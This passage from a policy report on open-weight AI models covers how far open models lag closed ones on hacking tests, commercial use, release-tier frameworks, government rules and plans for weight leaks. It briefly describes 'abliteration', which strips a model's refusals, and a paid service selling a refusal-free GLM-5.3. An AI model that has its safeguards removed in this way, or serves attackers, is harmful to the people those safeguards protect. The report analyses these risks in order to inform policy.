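Vetted hosted access would have solved the refusal problem if Hugging Face had arranged it beforehand. It might also have provided a better model, since CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. Many smaller victims would also be better off with hosted access of this kind. One reader of the disclosure asked whether a company without a rack of expensive chips could do this kind of analysis.

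With hosted access, though, Hugging Face would have had to send the log, which referred to working credentials, to another business in the middle of an attack. If it had chosen OpenAI, the log would have gone to the developer of the attacking models, although nobody at Hugging Face knew at the time that the models were OpenAI's. A local copy was therefore the safer choice, even though vetted access to a hosted model would probably have worked at least as well for the analysis. Hugging Face advises other organisations to have a capable local model ready before an incident. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

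The case shows that public weights were what this defender could get on short notice. It does not prove that defenders need public weights, because private copies for emergency teams, which Commey suggests, could meet the same need. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos has the better argument about hospitals, because few of them could have done what Hugging Face did.

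### How far open models trail closed ones

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. It applied that description if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of recalculations with randomly resampled test results. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to have the higher score outright. The six-month figure fits better with the gap in scores, which was about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

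In July, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the hacking ability of two open models with that of earlier closed ones on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks, which require a long series of steps. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied an Epoch AI index of hacking ability to GLM-5.3.

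| Test | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| Simulated networks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Index of hacking ability (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI's headline range for the gap is four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On the main simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than that range suggests, scoring below a closed model seven months older. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it used only a few networks, and none had defenders. Barry's figure for the newer GLM-5.3 is longer, but it comes from different tests, so it does not show that the gap has widened again.

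When progress is uneven, a lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in ability. AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The Decoder reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, far ahead of the open model Kimi K3. Epoch AI also suspects that its method understates the lag, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best closed models.

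A short lag limits the extra harm from a leak. Suppose a leaked closed model adds one unit of harm a month until someone publishes an open model equally useful to attackers. With a lag of seven months, a leak on the day the closed model launches adds seven units, and a leak five months later adds two. With a lag of four months, the first leak adds four units and the second adds none. A theft before launch could be worse than either leak, because the studies measure the lag from the launch date and the thief would have the model for longer than that.

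The lag also limits how much time a developer gains by keeping weights closed. AISI calls this preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. Landolt and colleagues estimate that a defender needs about 19 weeks to ship a patch for one flaw and get it onto every user's computer. The lag is four months (about 17 weeks) by one measurement and seven months (about 30 weeks) by another, so the time may be slightly too short or fairly comfortable, depending on which measurement is right. The Firefox experiment shows why a fix needs to reach users soon after it is published, since the published fix gives attackers a description of the flaw.

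The lag depends partly on developers' choices, because it measures how soon somebody published a comparable model. It would grow if the leading open developers started keeping their best models closed.

### Commercial use and research

Low cost is a major attraction for businesses. Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited* reports that Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase use Chinese open-weight models in their regular operations, at prices 60–90% below American alternatives. AISI found a similar difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, which cost $15.17 and $6.12 a task respectively on hacking tasks that both always solved.

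These savings are on the price of using a model. They don't include the hardware and staff costs of a company that runs its own copy, or measure how much more a company produces. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made closed models profitable. The first claim is surely an exaggeration, but the general point is plausible, and it suggests that earlier studies of open models would understate their present value.

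Open weights let researchers look inside a model and change it. AISI says some safety research, including work by its own Model Transparency team, requires the weights. Open weights also give researchers a version that stays the same, whereas a company can alter or withdraw a hosted model halfway through a study. There is much less evidence on how many discoveries depended on open weights, or how many researchers could have managed with private copies.

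### The difference permission makes

If GLM-5.3 had leaked in its finished form, people could have abliterated it in the same way, and Ament and colleagues' experiment would have worked just as well.

Permission matters much more for commercial use. Airbnb would be very unlikely to build its services on stolen weights, and a university might forbid its staff to use them. Hugging Face could technically have analysed the July attack with a leaked model, but running files of unknown origin on a network that somebody had just broken into would have been reckless. The large benefits to businesses and defenders therefore depend heavily on an official release, but a skilled attacker can gain without one.

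Unskilled attackers gain from convenient software, compressed versions and cheap hosting, all of which spread faster when suppliers can work openly. Abliteration.ai can advertise a modified GLM-5.3 and charge for it because Z.AI published the weights under a licence that lets small companies do so. A business selling access to stolen weights would have to hide to avoid legal action by the developer.

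## What developers and governments say should decide a release

Companies, researchers and governments disagree about what a developer should have to show before it publishes a model's weights. The sharpest public argument came in July 2026, when American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Participants said much more about authorised releases than about leaks.

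### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July 2026, technology companies published an open letter on open weights, which Microsoft hosts on its website. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, then the chief executive of Nvidia, led the effort. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. The signatories ask American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, give startups and researchers more access to computing power, and invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. They acknowledge that open weights carry risks but want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

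Under this approach, anyone who wants to restrict a release has to show harm first. That works fairly well for spam, because it builds up gradually and people can study it while the harm is still small. It works badly for a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, because the first evidence of harm might be an attack.

Many of the signatories would profit from more open models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their services, and that many backers of the letter want to curb the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that run open models. OpenAI and Google signed even though they, like Anthropic, still depend on closed models. They gave up little by signing, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publish anything.

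Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position in a post on 27 July. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and he thinks this danger is the same whether or not the weights are public. He also worries about cyberattacks and biological attacks, and thinks open weights may increase the risk of both. But he argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent such attacks, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to carry them out.

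Amodei also wants the United States to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He speaks favourably of industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. The tests would have to be global, so the Chinese government would need to agree to them. He thinks agreement may be possible on biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too.

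Mandatory testing would provide evidence before harm occurs, which is a clear advantage over the letter's approach. However, Amodei doesn't specify which results should block a release, or whether open models should meet a stricter standard than closed ones. A company that hosts a model can correct a fault the tests missed, so a single standard for both would leave the public less protected from faults in open models.

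Anthropic's proposals align with its commercial interest. All three measures would hinder at least some of its competitors, and a company that already tests its models would find mandatory testing easier than a newcomer would. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among the critics who say that greater scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies. The suspicion is reasonable, though it is a better objection to the design of the tests than to testing itself. An independent tester with published standards would make favouritism much harder.

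### Release in tiers

Other proposals would vary access according to how dangerous a model is. *Beyond the Binary*, written in July 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes that developers open a model only as far as they can demonstrate is safe. National AI safety institutes would develop the risk thresholds and testing methods. A developer could then present a "safety case", which combines precise claims about a model's safety with evidence and an argument connecting the two.

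Under this proposal, most models could remain open. If a model exceeded the safety thresholds but had a clear scientific benefit, only verified researchers could download it, much as researchers must apply for access to UK Biobank medical data. Others could experiment in a sandbox, a controlled environment that lets them use the model without receiving its weights. If no form of release were safe enough, the developer would keep the model closed.

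*Beyond the Binary* illustrates the need for common standards with two models from 2025. Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's update of its open model R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general tests and was published with few restrictions. As the report notes, general tests do not measure the danger that concerned Anthropic, so R1 may have been safer than the comparison suggests. Nobody could check, because Anthropic had not disclosed its specific tests and thresholds. The report's proposal does not specify thresholds either, and leaves others to set them.

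Toh and Jain's September 2026 proposal, MAIAM, is more definite and sorts models into three tiers. Models for learning (Tier 1) can have open weights. Models for research and development (Tier 2) can have open or gated weights, with more checks on users as capability rises. Developers would not publish the weights of the most capable models (Tier 3). Vetted organisations would use those models through hosted or similarly controlled access.

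An assessor gives a model four separate tier ratings, for its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its intended use and demonstrated safety (S). The highest rating decides the tier:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S).

A model rated 1, 1, 3 and 1 therefore belongs in Tier 3. This prevents a developer from offsetting a serious danger with good results elsewhere, but it can restrict harmless models. Toh and Jain assign Tier 3 to any model intended for operational use in aviation. Read literally, this would forbid publishing a small model that helps an airline schedule repairs, even if the model was useless to an attacker.

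Autonomy is hard to rate for the opposite reason. A model that takes only one step at a time in the developer's tests can work alone for days once somebody connects it to the right software. Toh and Jain themselves warn that tests of a released model reveal little about what users will turn it into. A cautious assessor would have to rate the most autonomous system that users could build from the model, which might move many Tier 2 models into Tier 3.

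Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign the tiers, with an international organisation setting common criteria. They accept that restricting the best models would concentrate power. Neither they nor the Centre for Future Generations sells models. But MAIAM relies on a separate limit on AI capability that Toh and Jain's organisation, the SAFE AI Foundation, has proposed, so the foundation has an interest in its adoption.

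### Green, yellow and red zones

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Z.AI and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety. Z.AI earns money from models whose weights it publishes, so it has a commercial reason to prefer rules that permit release. The framework still gives conditions under which a developer should withhold a model.

The assessment starts with "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines", which are early warning signs. Both come from a companion framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI and cover areas such as hacking and biological threats. The developer then considers four dimensions:

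- The deployment environment is where people will use the model, what they will use it for, and what rules and oversight will apply.
- The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause harm, including criminals, careless users and faults in the model.
- The enabling capability is what the model can do without its safeguards, including after a well-resourced user has trained it further.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

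A model crosses a threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues give no formula for this and instead recommend a "holistic judgment". Because a developer can't control who uses an open-weight model, they also recommend a lower capability threshold for it than for a hosted one, but they don't say how much lower.

Finally, the developer places the model in one of three zones.

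| Zone | Risk | Release allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if people modify the model for harm | Full release of the weights, with documentation and monitoring of the effects |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with protective measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Staged release, access for vetted researchers and auditors, gated access, or hosting while the developer evaluates a release |
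| Red | Unacceptable | None until a new assessment |

A developer cannot rely on a dangerous model's refusals to get it into the green zone, because the assessment includes versions of the model with its refusals removed.

The framework is less clear about how a staged release should end in the yellow zone. The zone's main protections stop working once the weights are public, so the last stage makes sense only if something has reduced the risk by then, such as patches for the flaws the model can exploit. The framework would be stronger if it required a developer to show that a model had moved into the green zone before the last stage.

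### Applying the zones to a hacking model

Suppose a developer has an unpublished model that builds working attacks for 10% of the software flaws in a test. The developer's team removes the model's refusals and trains it on security material, which raises the score to 30%. The best public model scores 20% after the same treatment, and the best closed model scores 45%. The new model needs eight data-centre chips to run.

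| Dimension | What the developer can measure | What it has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling capability | The score of 30% after tampering | How much more a better-funded team could achieve, and what score is too high |
| Threat source | The cost of eight chips | How many attackers would pay for them, and how soon somebody would offer a version without refusals |
| Deployment environment | Known uses of the developer's previous model | Where strangers will use this one |
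| Societal resilience | How quickly large software projects ship patches | How well hospitals, small companies and other countries will cope |

One assessor might put the model in the yellow zone and recommend a staged release because it is only ten percentage points better than the best public model and the most widely used software gets patches quickly. Another might give more weight to hospitals that take months to install a patch, and choose the red zone. They agree on every measurement but disagree about how much harm is acceptable and who would suffer it, and the framework has no common scale to settle this.

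Societal resilience is particularly difficult to assess. Tse and colleagues mean the resilience of the society that receives the model, and people in every country can download public weights. A developer that considers only its own country could publish a model that does most of its damage elsewhere. Using the least prepared country as the standard would block many useful releases. The developer has to choose between these standards, and using average resilience instead would hide the risk to the most vulnerable people.

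Comparing a new model only with closed ones can also understate what its release adds. Tse and colleagues call for lighter measures if a model is well below the best closed ones, and a developer might argue that its model's 30% is well below the closed model's 45%. But a criminal may be unable to use the closed model for attacks, because its safeguards block his requests or its provider bans him. For him, the new model's 30% is an improvement on the public model's 20%.

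Judgement is unavoidable here, but a developer can make its judgement easier to check. Before testing, it can publish the scores that would put the model in each zone and the groups whose safety it will consider. Otherwise, a developer that wants to release the weights can easily find a reason to choose yellow.

### American policy on open weights

In 2024 NTIA concluded that the evidence about the models of that time did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government prepare to monitor the risks and act as models improved. Two years later, the strongest open models came mostly from China, and the American debate was as much about competition as about safety.

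In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI that gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way of testing models' hacking abilities and to decide when a model should count as a "covered frontier model", according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). In July, after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, officials considered much stronger action against Chinese developers. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, summarising reporting by the *New York Times*, lists sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with those developers. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes slower methods, such as rules on what the government may buy and public pressure on American companies that use Chinese models.

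After protests from Silicon Valley, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. In August it presented companies with a voluntary testing framework that lets developers submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House does not plan to publish the framework, and that the text explicitly rules out reading it as a restriction on open models after their release. The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models* summarises a Bloomberg report that officials also told American companies that Chinese open-weight models would not have to undergo the tests.

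This policy tests models that their developers can still correct and leaves out models that developers can't correct. The omission has practical reasons. A Chinese company has little incentive to help the American government, which can also download and test a public model without anyone's permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.3. But testing a model after release can only help people prepare for its effects, not stop the developer from publishing a dangerous model.

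By November the administration had still not restricted American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. A Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, describes a proposal to make companies disclose on their websites that they use such models. It was unclear whether the proposal had much support. Disclosure might embarrass a company such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, but would not affect a criminal who downloads the same model.

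The administration has acted more firmly on hardware. On 16 November it issued rules to limit China's remote use of advanced American chips, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). These rules could slow the training of future Chinese models, published or not, but they will not affect weights that are already public.

### Published weights and export rules

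The US government has also used export law to control access to closed models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before sharing Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5 with any foreign national anywhere, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm Mayer Brown called a requirement this broad, on these legal grounds, "without precedent" in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A customer with employees in Canada challenged the order in court. The department withdrew it on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

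American export rules generally do not apply to information that its owner has published for anyone to use. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not published weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Published weights can therefore probably still be exported without a licence, while the government can still require one for a particular closed model, as it did in June. No known decision has tested this distinction since then.

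The government can require a licence if it considers a closed model too dangerous for foreigners to use, but the same law may no longer apply once the developer has published the weights. It is also unclear whether leaked weights would count as published, since their owner never agreed to release them. Even if a licence were still required, the requirement would do little to recover stolen weights, because a thief would ignore it.

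### European and Chinese rules

The European Union sets clearer duties for open-weight developers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. An open-source licence exempts developers from some documentation requirements, unless their model poses systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect the models from intruders, whether or not the developers plan to publish the weights.

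A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code emphasises safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to users because open-weight models are hard to monitor once released. Tse and colleagues add that anyone who significantly changes a model's abilities or systemic risk becomes responsible for it as its provider. A company that sells a version with its refusals removed could therefore be answerable to European regulators, though they would find it much harder to reach an anonymous uploader.

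China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on rules for disclosing risks, specify prohibited uses and clarify who is responsible for security. Tse and colleagues cite these recommendations in support of their approach. The recommendations would give users better information, but they don't specify when a developer should withhold a model, as the framework's red zone does.

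### Weight security and plans for a leak

Most of the proposals and policies treat publication as the developer's decision and have little to offer if somebody else makes it.

| Proposal or policy | Treatment of leaks |
|---|---|
| Industry letter | The signatories warn that closed models "can be breached" but propose no security measures |
| Amodei's post | None of his three measures covers the security of weights |
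| *Beyond the Binary* | Approved researchers would have to meet security standards that guard against leaks |
| MAIAM | Toh and Jain accept that weights leak, and expect the tiers only to make it rarer for the most capable models to spread |
| Concordia AI and Z.AI framework | No security standard for unpublished weights, but a recommendation to act with platforms and users if a public model proves too dangerous |

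The letter's signatories are right that intruders can breach closed models, but they don't try to show that a leak is likely or that it would do more harm than a release. They could equally have used the risk of a breach to argue for better security.

It is surprising that Amodei's list omits weight security, because theft would defeat the measures he does include. A government that stole an American model would not need to train or distil its own, though it would still need some chips to run it. Anthropic's own policies cover weight security, so Amodei presumably thinks it matters, but he doesn't ask governments to require it here.

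Tse and colleagues could easily extend their zones to leaks. A developer could assess each unpublished checkpoint as if somebody had already released it without refusals or documentation, and give the strongest protection to those in the red zone. It would then know which checkpoints would be most harmful if leaked, and could write the warnings to defenders in advance.

The EU comes closest to requiring weight security before release. Under the code of practice, developers of models with systemic risk commit to protecting them against theft and unauthorised release until they publish or securely delete the weights. They must name the kinds of attacker they intend to stop, including insiders. The code exempts a model that is less capable than one already available for download, because leaking it should add little risk. This is generally sensible, but a model that is weaker overall could still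 be better at one dangerous task.

The code also asks developers to report a serious security breach, including the theft of a model, within five days. The AI Act requires them to tell regulators about possible corrective measures. These rules help a government respond, but they do not require the developer to decide beforehand who will warn software maintainers, whether to confirm that leaked files are genuine, or when an official release would help.

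California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but it sets no minimum level of security. These developers must also describe how they would respond to critical safety incidents, which is the closest the law comes to requiring a plan for a leak. However, the law counts a theft of weights as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. A leak like LLaMA's, with no known victims, would not qualify, even though a warning would be most useful before anyone is hurt.
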